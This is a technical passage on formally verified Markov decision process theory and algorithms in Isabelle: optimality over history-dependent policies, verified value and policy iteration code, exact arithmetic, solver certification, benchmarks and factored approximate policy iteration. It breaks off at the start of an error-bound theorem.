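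Infinite runs are harder to handle because each one may have probability 0, as in an endless series of coin tosses. Adding up the probabilities of single runs then gives only 0. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which Hölzl proved in Isabelle, solves this problem. Given a probability distribution for the next step after every finite history, it provides a probability measure on infinite sequences that agrees with those distributions on every finite beginning.

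The measure also covers events that no finite number of steps can settle, such as the agent never reaching B. The probability that the first $n$ attempts all fail is $0.5^n$. Never reaching B requires this for every $n$, and $0.5^n$ approaches 0 as $n$ grows, so the event has probability 0. The discounted return of a run becomes a random variable, with a full distribution and not only an average.

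Hölzl's work on MDPs is mostly about the probability of reaching given sets of states. Chevallier notes that it has no general reward function or discount factor. It also does not support randomized choices of action, so Schäffeler wrote a new definition of MDPs but kept the method for building runs.

### Policies, rewards and values

In the Isabelle entry a policy has the type

```
(state × action) list ⇒ state ⇒ action pmf
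```

A history-dependent policy takes the list of past state-action pairs and the current state, and returns a probability distribution over actions (a `pmf`, short for probability mass function). This is the most general kind of policy for an agent that can see the current state. A Markov policy is a special case that uses only the current state and the number of steps so far.

There may be countably infinitely many states and actions. Every state must allow at least one action, the discount factor must be at least 0 and below 1, and a single bound must hold for all rewards. The last condition matters when there are infinitely many states. Suppose state $k$ gives a reward of $2^k$ and leads to state $k+1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted rewards from state 0 are $1, 1.8, 3.24, \dots$, and their sum is infinite.

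The construction of runs also works for uncountable state spaces, given some measurability conditions, but the theorems about values do not extend that far.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz define the value of a policy as the limit, as $n$ goes to infinity, of the expected discounted reward over the first $n$ steps, using the measure on runs. They prove that this limit equals both the expected return of the whole infinite run and the series of discounted average rewards that CertRL uses as its definition. Schäffeler agrees with Vajjha and colleagues that the definition through runs is hard to work with, but considers it simpler and more natural. Later proofs can use the series because the two definitions have been proved equal. This approach also requires proving that each infinite sum converges and each integral exists before rearranging it.

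The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the supremum, or least upper bound, of the values of all history-dependent, randomized policies starting from $s$. The definition uses a supremum rather than a maximum because no policy has yet been shown to attain this value.

### Replacing the history by the step number

The first theorem in the chain removes the history. For any policy $\pi$ and starting state, there is a Markov policy $\sigma$ with the same value. At step $n$ in state $x$, it chooses action $a$ with probability

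$$\sigma_n(a \mid x) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(\text{action } a \text{ at step } n \;\big|\; \text{state } x \text{ at step } n\big).$$

In words, $\sigma$ averages the behaviour of $\pi$ over all the histories that could have led to $x$. If $\pi$ can never reach $x$ at step $n$, then $\sigma$ may choose any allowed action there.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Suppose the state at step $n$ has the same distribution under both policies. By definition, $\sigma$ chooses each action in each state as often as $\pi$ does, so the state-action pair at step $n$ has the same distribution under both. The next state depends only on the current pair, so the state at step $n+1$ also has the same distribution under both. The expected reward at each step depends only on the distribution of the pair at that step, so the two policies have the same value.

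For example, suppose an agent in A tosses a fair coin to choose between "stay" and "go", then repeats that choice for as long as it remains in A. This policy depends on history, because an agent in A at step 1 may have stayed or may have tried to leave and failed. These cases have probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, so an agent in A at step 1 chooses "go" with probability 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The matching Markov policy chooses "go" in A with probability $1/(2^n+1)$ at step $n$, which is 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5 for the first three steps. Both policies have value $(10 + 16.36)/2 = 13.18$.

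Their runs still differ. The first agent stays forever with probability 0.5, while the Markov agent does so with probability only about 0.21, because it makes a new random choice at every step. Matching therefore preserves expected rewards but not the distribution of returns. The argument would not work for an agent whose goal is, for example, to maximize the probability of a return above some threshold.

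The matching policy can also depend on the starting state. That does no harm here, because $V^*$ is defined separately for each state.

### The Bellman equation for all policies

The next step is to prove that $V^*$ is the unique fixed point of the optimality operator $T_*$, which now takes a supremum over actions. Allowing randomized actions does not change this operator, because an average of scores is never above their supremum. The contraction argument from the Coq proof carries over to bounded functions on a countable set of states, so $T_*$ has exactly one fixed point. Two inequalities identify it as $V^*$:

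$$T_* v \le v \;\Rightarrow\; V^* \le v, \qquad\qquad v \le T_* v \;\Rightarrow\; v \le V^*.$$

They look like contraction coinduction, but $V^*$ now stands for the best value over all policies, so each inequality needs an argument about policies.

For the left-hand one, take a Markov policy that uses the decision rules $d_0, d_1, d_2, \dots$ in turn. Since $T_*$ is at least as large as the operator of any single rule, and these operators preserve order,

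$$v \ge T_{d_0} v \ge T_{d_0} T_{d_1} v \ge T_{d_0} T_{d_1} T_{d_2} v \ge \dots$$

After $n$ rules, the right-hand side is the expected discounted reward of the first $n$ steps plus $\gamma^n$ times an average of $v$. Because $v$ is bounded, the second term goes to zero as $n$ grows, so $v$ is at least the value of the policy. This holds for every Markov policy and, by the matching theorem, for every history-dependent policy.

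For the right-hand inequality, let $\varepsilon > 0$ and let $d$ be a decision rule such that $v \le T_d v + \varepsilon$ in every state. An agent that uses $d$ forever loses at most $\varepsilon$ per step relative to $v$, or at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total after discounting. Its value is therefore at least $v - \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Since this holds for every $\varepsilon > 0$, $v \le V^*$.

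This second argument needs one decision rule that is nearly best in all states at once. Puterman's book uses such a rule without proving that it exists, a gap that Chevallier and Fleuriot found when they formalized the proof. A supremum taken state by state need not be close to any single candidate. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the supremum (1, 1), and neither is close to it. Decision rules avoid this problem because the value of $T_d v$ in a state depends only on what $d$ does in that state, so one can choose a nearly best action for each state and combine the choices into one rule.

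Chevallier wrote in 2024 that an earlier thesis by Schäffeler did not discuss the gap. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz had already credited Chevallier and Fleuriot with discovering it, and supplied the missing argument, in their 2023 paper. Chevallier's repair is for finite MDPs, while Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's also covers countably many states and actions.

### When some policy attains the optimum

If every state allows only finitely many actions, the supremum in $T_*$ is a maximum. The conclusion in Isabelle is

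```
∃d ∈ DD. νb_opt = νb (mk_stationary_det d)
```

where `DD` is the set of deterministic decision rules, `νb_opt` is $V^*$, and `mk_stationary_det d` is the policy that uses `d` at every step. As in CertRL, the greedy policy under $V^*$ is optimal, but the set of states can now be infinite.

With infinitely many actions, there may be no optimal policy. For example, a single state might have actions 1, 2, 3 and so on, where action $k$ gives a reward of $1 - 1/k$ and leads back to the same state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the optimal value is 10, but every policy has a lower value because each reward is below 1. Always choosing action 1000 gives a value of 9.99. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove more generally that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a stationary deterministic policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in all states.

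They also show that history and randomization never make the difference between attaining the optimum and missing it. Suppose that some policy, however complicated, attains $V^*$ from every state, and let $d_0$ be its rule for the first step. From the second step on it can earn at most $V^*$, so

$$V^* \le T_{d_0} V^* \le T_* V^* = V^*.$$

All these terms are equal, so using $d_0$ at every step is also optimal. If $d_0$ randomizes in some state, its average score there equals the highest score, so each action it uses with positive probability must have that score. Picking one such action in each state gives a deterministic optimal policy.

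### Why the wider comparison matters

The table shows five ways to behave in state A of the two-state example.

| Behaviour in A | Kind of policy | Value from A |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | Stationary, deterministic | 10 |
| Choose once by coin toss, then repeat the choice | History-dependent, randomized | 13.18 |
| Stay three times, then go | Markov, deterministic | 14.64 |
| Toss a coin at every step | Stationary, randomized | 15.38 |
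| Always go | Stationary, deterministic | 16.36 |

CertRL's theorem compares only the first and last rows of the table. The Isabelle theorem covers all five rows and the infinitely many policies that the table leaves out.

Counting steps can help an agent even when the next state depends only on the present. The process that stops after four steps has the same transition probabilities, but no stationary policy is optimal there because the best action depends on the number of steps left. A theorem restricted to stationary deterministic policies would correctly rank "stay" above "go" in that problem but would miss the better policy. With an infinite horizon and a constant discount factor, an agent in A always faces the same future problem, and the Isabelle proof confirms that it then gains nothing from counting steps.

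The wider class also includes the policies of agents that learn. A Q-learning program chooses its actions based on the transitions it has seen, so its behaviour in a fixed MDP is a history-dependent policy. The theorem therefore implies that no learning method has an expected discounted return above $V^*$, counting the rewards it collects while learning. The theorem gives no lower bound on that return.

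### Chevallier and Fleuriot's slices

Chevallier and Fleuriot's separate Isabelle development, which Chevallier's thesis presents in full, uses "slices", one for each time step, instead of a measure on infinite runs. A slice contains every state the agent could be in at that step, and other functions give the probability of each state and the expected reward.

The first action is a free choice, and a stationary policy determines the rest. If an agent in A first stays and then always chooses "go", the first three slices are {A}, {A} and {A, B}. The expected rewards at these steps are 1, 0 and 1. The third is 1 because the agent is in B with probability 0.5 and earns 2 there. The full discounted sum is $1 + 0.9 \cdot 16.36 \approx 15.73$, which is the action value of "stay" under the policy "go". Chevallier derives the Bellman equation by splitting off the first slice and taking the limit.

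This derivation requires the discounted sum to converge. A discount factor below 1 is enough, but Chevallier also allows $\gamma = 1$ if, after some fixed number of steps, every state in the slice is terminal, meaning that the agent can never leave it or receive any more reward. This condition can fail even when the agent reaches a terminal state with probability 1. If B gave no reward, an agent that kept choosing "go" would do so, but A would remain in every slice because "go" can fail any number of times in a row.

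To prove that an optimal policy exists, Chevallier assumes $\gamma < 1$ and uses matrices. Let $P_\pi$ be the transition matrix of a policy $\pi$ and $r_\pi$ its vector of expected immediate rewards. Then $V_\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi$. If $v = T_* v$, then $v \ge r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi v$ for every policy $\pi$, which rearranges to $(I - \gamma P_\pi)\,v \ge r_\pi$. The inverse matrix has no negative entries, so multiplying by it preserves the inequality and gives $v \ge V_\pi$. Equality holds for a policy that takes the best action in each state, so that policy is optimal.

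Chevallier prefers matrices to the Giry monad, which CertRL and Schäffeler and Abdulaziz use, because machine learning researchers know matrices better. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's approach is still similar to Chevallier's. They construct runs with the monad, but then switch to linear operators that act like transition matrices, and they prove the same inverse formula. Using matrices also took extra work, because Isabelle's standard vectors came with the Euclidean norm and the proof requires the largest absolute entry. Chevallier therefore had to represent value functions by another type and prove many facts about matrix multiplication again.

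The more important difference is the set of policies over which each development proves optimality. Chevallier considers only stationary deterministic policies on a finite set of states. In the thesis, Chevallier announces a proof that such policies are sufficient, but the formal argument assumes the restriction and relies on Puterman's book for the general claim. Of the two Isabelle developments, only the one by Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proves that history-dependent policies cannot do better.

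Chevallier also follows Hölzl in identifying an action with its distribution over next states, so a state cannot have two actions with the same transition probabilities but different rewards. For instance, a modeller could not add an action "idle" to state A that keeps the agent there for a reward of 0, because it would be the same action as "stay". The modeller would have to add a second copy of A instead.

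To show how others might use the library, Chevallier formalizes a small game in which a player on a 10-by-10 grid tries to trap a creature that fills squares with lava. Once Isabelle has checked that the game is a finite MDP, the general theorem implies that an optimal strategy exists. Finding the strategy is harder, because a state records two positions and the set of lava-filled squares. This gives $100 \cdot 100 \cdot 2^{100}$ possible states, or about $10^{34}$, far too many to list in a table of values.

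## Verified value iteration and policy iteration as running programs

To run value iteration, a program has to decide when to stop, store the MDP and the current estimate in memory, and use numbers that a machine can add and multiply. A proof that value iteration converges to $V^*$ does not cover these steps, and neither the Coq proofs nor Chevallier and Fleuriot's Isabelle proofs extend to executable code. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025) verify five algorithms down to executable code in *Verified Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes*. Their 2023 paper at the AI conference AAAI describes the method and tests the programs on planning problems. All the programs require finitely many states and actions.

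### When value iteration can stop

Value iteration may never reach $V^*$ exactly. In the two-state example, the guess for B after $n$ rounds is $20(1-0.9^n)$, which is always below 20. The program can't compute the distance from the guess to $V^*$, because $V^*$ is unknown, but it can compute how much the last round changed the guess.

Let $v$ be the current guess, $w = T_* v$ the next one, and $\delta = \|w - v\|$ the change. Since $V^*$ is a fixed point of $T_*$,

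$$\|w - V^*\| = \|T_* v - T_* V^*\| \le \gamma \|v - V^*\| \le \gamma\,(\delta + \|w - V^*\|),$$

and solving for $\|w - V^*\|$ gives $\|w - V^*\| \le \gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

This bounds the error of the values, but the user wants a policy. Let $d$ be the greedy policy under $w$, so that $T_d w = T_* w$. Its value function $V_d$ is a fixed point of $T_d$, and therefore

$$\|V_d - w\| \le \|T_d V_d - T_d w\| + \|T_* w - T_* v\| \le \gamma \|V_d - w\| + \gamma\delta.$$

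Hence $\|V_d - w\|$ is also at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Adding the two bounds puts $V_d$ within $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of $V^*$. The program can thus stop as soon as

$$\delta < \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma},$$

and the greedy policy is then $\varepsilon$-optimal, meaning that its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in every state. The conclusion in Isabelle, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every starting guess `v`, is

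```
dist (νb (mk_stationary_det (vi_policy eps v))) νb_opt < eps
```

where `vi_policy` runs value iteration until the test succeeds and returns the greedy policy. Since `νb_opt` is the optimum over all history-dependent policies, the guarantee covers that whole class.

The loop also terminates, because each round multiplies the change by at most $\gamma$. For $\varepsilon \le 0$ the test could never succeed, so the Isabelle function returns after one round, and the theorem does not apply.

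In the two-state example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold is $0.1 \cdot 0.1/1.8 \approx 0.0056$. The change from $V_n$ to $V_{n+1}$ is $2 \cdot 0.9^n$, which first falls below the threshold at $n = 56$. The program returns $V_{57}$, whose distance to $V^*$ is 0.0493. The theorem guarantees a distance below 0.05, so the bound on the values is nearly tight. The policy has been optimal since $V_3$, long before the program stops. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the number of rounds from 57 to 826.

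### Policy iteration as a complete loop

The Isabelle version of policy iteration has no $\varepsilon$. It computes the values of the current policy $d$ exactly, by solving the linear system $(I - \gamma P_d)V = r_d$, where $P_d$ is the policy's transition matrix and $r_d$ its reward vector. For "go" in the example the system is

$$0.55\,x - 0.45\,y = 0, \qquad 0.1\,y = 2,$$

with the solution $y = 20$ and $x = 180/11$. The program solves such systems with Gauss-Jordan elimination, which René Thiemann and Akihisa Yamada had already verified in Isabelle.

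CertRL handles tied actions by comparing values. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz instead keep the current action in every state where it is still among the best, and stop when the policy no longer changes. If an improvement step leaves the values the same, those values are already optimal, so every current action is among the best and the policy stays the same. Every change of policy therefore raises the value of some state and lowers none, which can happen only finitely often.

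The correctness theorem states that, for any deterministic starting policy, the returned policy has exactly the value $V^*$. Unlike the Coq lemmas linked in the *CertRL* paper, the theorem covers the whole loop, including termination.

### Gauss-Seidel value iteration

Gauss-Seidel value iteration overwrites each value as soon as it has computed the new one, which can save many rounds. For example, suppose a corridor has states numbered 0 to 9, where each state leads to the one below it and state 0 leads back to itself. The step from 1 to 0 gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. If all values start at zero, ordinary value iteration takes nine rounds to find the value of state 9. Gauss-Seidel finds all ten values in one round if it updates the states from 0 upwards, but takes nine rounds if it updates them from 9 downwards.

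To analyse a sweep, fix a policy with transition matrix $P$ and reward vector $r$. Split $P$ into $P^L$, which contains the transitions to lower-numbered states, and $P^U$, which contains the rest. When the sweep reaches a state, the lower-numbered states already have their new values, so the new guess $w$ satisfies

$$w = r + \gamma P^L w + \gamma P^U v, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w = (I - \gamma P^L)^{-1}(r + \gamma P^U v).$$

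This is an example of a matrix splitting, which decomposes $I - \gamma P$ as $Q - R$, where $Q^{-1}$ and $R$ have no negative entries, and repeats the update $v \mapsto Q^{-1}(r + Rv)$. The update leaves $v$ unchanged exactly when $(Q - R)v = r$, so its only fixed point is the value function of the policy. Ordinary value iteration uses $Q = I$ and $R = \gamma P$, while Gauss-Seidel uses $Q = I - \gamma P^L$ and $R = \gamma P^U$.

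The contraction factor is the largest row sum of $Q^{-1}R$. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that a splitting with a smaller $R$ never has a larger factor. Since $\gamma P^U \le \gamma P$ in every entry, Gauss-Seidel has a factor of at most $\gamma$, but it is not always faster. In the two-state example, B depends only on itself, so its error shrinks by exactly a tenth per round in any update order, and the stopping test succeeds no sooner.

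When the algorithm also chooses actions, the convergence proof requires a policy that gives the highest new value in every state. Puterman's textbook assumes that such a policy exists, while Schäffeler and Abdulaziz construct it one state at a time, in order. The new value of state $s$ depends only on the actions in states up to $s$, so they keep the choices already made and add the best action for $s$. The earlier choices don't prevent $s$ from reaching its highest value, because they maximize the values of the earlier states, and the new value of $s$ weights those values by non-negative probabilities.

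Puterman also does not prove that the final policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal. He selects that policy with an ordinary value-iteration step, but Schäffeler's proof needs a Gauss-Seidel step there, so the verified algorithm differs slightly from the textbook one. With that change, the threshold from ordinary value iteration still works, and the theorem again guarantees an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy.

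### Modified policy iteration

A round of value iteration compares all the actions in every state, even if the greedy policy stays the same for many rounds. Policy iteration compares actions rarely but has to solve a linear system each time. Modified policy iteration is a compromise. It chooses the greedy policy $d$ under the current guess $v$ and then applies that policy's own operator several times:

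$$v \mapsto T_d^{\,m+1} v.$$

With $m = 0$ this is value iteration, since $T_d v = T_* v$. As $m$ grows, the result approaches $V_d$, the guess policy iteration would use. The theorem allows $m$ to vary from round to round.

The proof requires a starting guess $v$ with $v \le T_* v$. Then $v \le T_d v$, and because $T_d$ preserves order, further applications never lower the guess. The new guess $w$ is therefore at least $T_* v$, the result of one round of value iteration. It is also at most $V^*$, because contraction coinduction gives $v \le V_d$ and hence $w \le V_d \le V^*$. Finally, $w \le T_d w \le T_* w$, so $w$ meets the starting condition for the next round. The guesses thus stay between those of value iteration and $V^*$, and they converge to $V^*$ because value iteration does.

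An initial guess of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ in every state always works, where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward in the MDP. This is the value of getting the lowest reward forever. The verified program starts from such a guess and returns an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy for every $\varepsilon > 0$.

In the two-state example the lowest reward is 0, so the program starts from zero. With $m = 4$ it applies the chosen policy five times per round. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it compares the actions 13 times before it stops, while value iteration compares them 57 times.

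### Backward induction for a fixed number of steps

If the process ends after $N$ steps, no stopping rule is needed. Backward induction starts with the final rewards $u_N(s) = r_N(s)$ and works towards the present:

$$u_t(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, u_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

The finite-horizon program does not discount rewards, because a sum of $N$ bounded rewards is always finite. It returns the optimal values and a table with one action for each state and step. CertRL's finite-horizon theorem compares only lists of decision rules, whereas Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove optimality over all history-dependent, randomized policies.

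In the two-state example with no discounting and no final reward, "stay" is the better action in state A with one or two steps left. With three steps left, both actions are worth 3, and the program breaks the tie by taking the lowest-numbered action. With four steps left, "go" is worth 4.5 and "stay" is worth 4.

### From mathematical functions to arrays

The Isabelle definition of value iteration works on functions from states to real numbers, which a computer cannot handle directly. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz therefore wrote a second version that works on arrays and proved that the two agree. This technique is known as refinement. The main lemma, with some prefixes removed, is

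```
map_to_bfun (L_code v) = Lb (map_to_bfun v)
```

Here `L_code` is the program for one round, `Lb` is $T_*$, and `map_to_bfun` turns an array into the value function it represents. Running `L_code` on an array and then converting the result gives the same function as converting the array first and then applying $T_*$. This requires only that the array is well formed and has one entry per state. Further lemmas extend the agreement to the whole loop and to the returned policy, so the $\varepsilon$-optimality guarantee also holds for the code without a second contraction argument.

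The program stores the MDP as an array with one entry per state. Each entry is a red-black tree, a kind of balanced search tree, that maps every action to its reward and a list of possible next states with their probabilities. For the action "go" in state A, the tree holds the reward 0 and the list (A, 1/2), (B, 1/2). The lists omit transitions with probability 0, so these take up no space.

Isabelle's built-in mechanism for replacing mathematical objects with data structures uses the same replacement everywhere in a program. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz needed different replacements in different places, so they proved the code correct for any data structure that meets a short list of requirements and chose the actual structures afterwards.

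Another difficulty was that the first version fixed the set of states at compile time, because it represented them as the elements of an Isabelle type. The current version uses the natural numbers as states. If the input has $n$ states, these are the numbers from 0 to $n-1$, and every larger number is a dummy state whose only action gives no reward and leads back to the same state. The general theorems apply to this padded MDP because they allow countably many states.

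The theorems also assume that the input is an MDP, and the program checks this before it starts. Every state must have an action, each list of probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1, all next states must exist, and the discount factor must be at least 0 and below 1. The parser that reads the input file is not verified. Isabelle's code generator translates the definitions into the programming language Standard ML, and the guarantee depends on that translation being correct.

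### Exact fractions and floating-point numbers

The verified programs represent real numbers as exact fractions, with whole numbers of any size as numerator and denominator. This avoids rounding, but the fractions get longer with every round. In the two-state example, the guess for B after 57 rounds is a fraction in lowest terms with a 56-digit denominator. The fractions grow faster in Gauss-Seidel because it reuses new values within a sweep, so they lengthen even during a single round.

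Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also export a version that uses ordinary floating-point numbers. It runs the same algorithm but loses the guarantee, because the proofs are about real numbers and rounding errors can accumulate. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 ten times gives slightly less than 1, so an exact check that probabilities sum to 1 would reject a valid input. The floating-point export therefore treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than $10^{-8}$. A chain of "equal" numbers can then end far from where it started, so this is not a true equality. Careful control of the rounding direction can make floating-point results sound, but these programs don't use it.

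### Certifying a candidate from another solver

The proof of the stopping rule never uses where the guess $v$ came from. An unverified solver can therefore do the long computation in fast floating-point arithmetic and hand over its final values. The verified program applies $T_*$ once in exact arithmetic and measures the change. By contraction,

$$\|v - V^*\| \le \|v - T_* v\| + \gamma\|v - V^*\|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|v - V^*\| \le \frac{\|v - T_* v\|}{1-\gamma}.$$

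Isabelle contains this bound as a lemma. A related function returns the greedy policy under $T_* v$ and the number $2\gamma\|v - T_* v\|/(1-\gamma)$, and a theorem guarantees that the policy's value is within that number of the optimum. The solver therefore has to supply only the candidate values, which serve as their own certificate.

Suppose a solver returns the values 16.36 and 20 for the two-state example. One exact round gives 16.362 and 20, a change of 0.002. This guarantees that the solver's values are within 0.02 of the optimum. Their true error is about 0.004. The bound for the policy is 0.036, which is below $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the program can return "go" immediately.

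Now suppose the solver has a bug and returns 10 and 20, the values of always staying. The first exact round changes the guess for A by 3.5, far above the threshold of 0.0056. Value iteration converges from any starting guess, so the verified program continues, and the test succeeds after nine more rounds. A bad candidate makes the program take longer but cannot lead to a wrong answer. The extra rounds can be slow in exact arithmetic, so the method is practical only if the solver is usually accurate.

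### Benchmarks from a planning competition

Schäffeler's 2023 paper tests the programs on 47 problems from ten domains of the 2018 International Planning Competition, such as controlling elevators and crossing traffic. Each program received the MDP as an explicit list of states and transitions and had four hours and 4 GB of memory per problem. The discounted problems used $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, which gives a stopping threshold of about 0.0013. The finite-horizon problems had 50 steps and no discounting.

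The rival systems were PRISM and Storm, two established model checkers for probabilistic systems. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz added support for discount factors to both. PRISM ran with floating-point numbers and Storm with exact arithmetic. The table gives the total number of problems solved across the ten domains.

| Algorithm | PRISM, floating point | Isabelle code, exact | Isabelle code, floating point |
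|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 35 | 24 | 41 |
| Gauss-Seidel value iteration | 35 | 19 | 41 |
| Policy iteration | 35 | 14 | 22 |
| Modified policy iteration | 35 | 27 | 42 |
| Backward induction | 42 | 27 | 40 |

For most algorithms, code generated from Isabelle ran about as fast as PRISM when both used floating-point numbers. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz attribute this partly to PRISM being a general tool, optimized for compactly described systems rather than explicit lists. The exception is policy iteration, where PRISM approximates the value of each policy, while the Isabelle code solves the linear system by elimination, which takes work that grows with the cube of the number of states.

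Exact arithmetic reduced the number of problems solved by 17 for value iteration and by 22 for Gauss-Seidel. Storm, which also gives exact results, solved 29 problems, about twice as many as the verified policy iteration. Schäffeler's thesis describes ordinary value iteration as the most efficient verified method in practice, but with exact arithmetic, modified policy iteration solved three more problems than value iteration did. Schäffeler also writes that the exact programs can handle up to hundreds of thousands of states.

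In the certification runs, a hand-written Gauss-Seidel solver in Rust computed the candidate values, and verified value iteration performed the final exact step. Together they solved 40 problems, compared with 24 for verified value iteration alone. The floating-point version solved 41, but its answers are not guaranteed to be $\varepsilon$-optimal, while those of the combined method are. The combined method solved five more problems than PRISM, partly because the Rust solver is fast.

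With a Gauss-Seidel sweep as the final step, the program certified 37 problems, three fewer than with value iteration. The three it missed were the problems based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. Gauss-Seidel probably failed on these because its fractions grow within the sweep.

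## Approximate policy iteration for factored decision processes

The programs in the planning-competition tests read every state from an explicit list. For many systems, such a list is too long to store. A network of $n$ computers, each either working or broken, has $2^n$ states, so 40 computers give about $10^{12}$. Storing one 8-byte value per state would take almost nine terabytes, not counting the transitions. But the network can have a short description, because the next status of each computer depends on only a few others.

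*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) presents a version of policy iteration that works from the factored description of the process without listing its states. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2025) verifies this algorithm in Isabelle, down to runnable code. Because the algorithm uses approximate values, its policy may fall short of the optimum, and the theorem bounds how far.

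### A ring of three computers

In a factored MDP, a state assigns a value to each of $n$ variables. For every action, each variable has its own table of probabilities for its next value, and this table depends only on a few variables, called its scope. Given the current state, the variables change independently, so the probability of a whole next state is a product:

$$p(x' \mid x,a) = \prod_{i} p_i(x'_i \mid x,a).$$

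The reward is a sum of functions that also have small scopes.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz illustrate this with three computers in a ring. At each step, an administrator either does nothing or restarts one computer, which is then certain to work at the next step. A computer that is not restarted works at the next step with probability 0.9 if it and its predecessor both work now, 0.7 if only the computer itself works, 0.2 if only its predecessor works, and 0.1 if neither works. Each working computer adds a reward of 1 per step, restarts carry no penalty, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Three tables with four rows each describe the transitions under "do nothing", while an explicit MDP needs 64 probabilities for that action. For 40 computers, 40 such tables are enough.

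The value function does not inherit this structure. Under the best policy for the ring, the values with 0, 1, 2 and 3 working computers are 22.46, 24.58, 26.48 and 27.72. Each additional computer adds less than the one before, so no sum of separate contributions from the three computers gives these values exactly. In a larger ring, a failure can eventually affect every other computer, and the exact value may depend on the states of all the computers jointly.

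### Weighted sums and decision lists

The algorithm therefore approximates the values by a weighted sum of basis functions,

$$v_w(x) = \sum_j w_j h_j(x),$$

which the user chooses in advance. For the ring they are the constant 1 and, for each computer, a function that is 1 if it works and 0 if it is broken. The expected value of such a function at the next step is just the probability that the computer will work, which depends on two computers at most. The score of an action is thus a sum of small functions too.

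A greedy policy for $v_w$ still has to name an action in every state. To store it compactly, Guestrin and colleagues assume that there is a default action and that every other action changes the behaviour of only a few variables. They then compute each action's bonus, the amount by which its score exceeds that of the default. In the ring the default is to do nothing. If all computers have the same weight $w$, restarting a computer has these bonuses:

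| The computer | Its predecessor | Bonus of a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | Broken | $0.9 \cdot 0.9\,w = 0.81\,w$ |
| Broken | Working | $0.9 \cdot 0.8\,w = 0.72\,w$ |
| Working | Broken | $0.9 \cdot 0.3\,w = 0.27\,w$ |
| Working | Working | $0.9 \cdot 0.1\,w = 0.09\,w$ |

Sorting all positive bonuses from highest to lowest gives a decision list. The agent takes the action of the first entry that matches the current state, or the default action if none match. For positive $w$, the administrator restarts a broken computer with a broken predecessor if there is one, otherwise any broken computer, and an arbitrary computer if all three work. The list has 13 entries for these three computers and would have 161 for 40.

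### Choosing the weights

Exact policy iteration would now solve one equation per state to evaluate the policy $\pi$. The approximate version looks for weights that come as close as possible to satisfying those equations. It minimizes the largest difference between $v_w$ and $T_\pi v_w$ over all states. This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints: minimize $\varphi$ subject to

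$$\varphi \ge v_w(x) - (T_\pi v_w)(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi \ge (T_\pi v_w)(x) - v_w(x) \quad\text{for every state } x.$$

The algorithm then computes a greedy policy and the Bellman error, $\|T_* v_w - v_w\|$, for the new weights. It stops when the weights repeat, when the error is below a chosen threshold, or after a fixed number of rounds.

On the ring, the algorithm starts with zero weights. No restart has a positive bonus, so the first policy does nothing. Fitting that policy gives each computer a weight of 3.57, which leads to the decision list above. Fitting the new policy in the second round gives a constant of 23.65 and a weight of 1.92 per computer. The decision list stays the same, so the third round produces the same weights and the algorithm stops.

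| Working computers | Weighted sum $v_w$ | After one Bellman step | True value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.42 | 29.13 | 27.72 |
| 2 | 27.50 | 27.79 | 26.48 |
| 1 | 25.58 | 25.58 | 24.58 |
| 0 | 23.65 | 23.37 | 22.46 |

The Bellman error is 0.29, but the weighted sum is up to 1.70 away from the policy's true values. Weights of 22.72 for the constant and 1.75 for each computer would keep the sum within about 0.26 of the true values, but their Bellman error would be larger. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz describe the chosen weights as the best possible estimate of the policy's values, which is wrong for the ring. The Isabelle text printed with the preprint of their *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) correctly defines them as the weights that minimize the Bellman error.

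### Eliminating variables one at a time

The linear program has few variables but two constraints for every state, so it is still exponentially large. Guestrin and colleagues replace each family of constraints by a single one, which requires $\varphi$ to be at least the maximum of a sum of small functions. They compute such a maximum without trying every state. Take four yes-or-no variables $t$, $u$, $y$ and $z$, and the sum

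$$F(t,u) + G(t,y) + H(u,z) + K(y,z).$$

Only the last two terms involve $z$, so for each of the four combinations of $u$ and $y$, one can find the better choice of $z$ and record the result in a new function $E(u,y)$. The remaining problem has three variables, and the same step removes the next one. The whole procedure takes 23 arithmetic operations, compared with 63 for trying all 16 states.

The weights are unknown in the linear program, so the maximum cannot be computed beforehand. Each entry of $E$ instead becomes an extra variable, with one constraint for each choice of $z$. Each constraint requires the variable to be at least $H + K$. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that the resulting program allows exactly the same $\varphi$ and weights as the one with a constraint for every state. The action depends on the decision list, so the algorithm builds a separate set of constraints for each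 entry in the list. It excludes states that match an earlier entry by giving them the value $-\infty$ in the maximum.

The reduction in constraints depends on how many variables appear together in the new functions, because their tables grow exponentially with that number. With four computers in the ring, the verified program generates 2,578 constraints for the factored version, while the direct version would need 32. The factored version becomes smaller only at 15 computers, with 48,778 constraints against 65,536.

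### What the error bound guarantees

The conclusion of the main Isabelle theorem is

```
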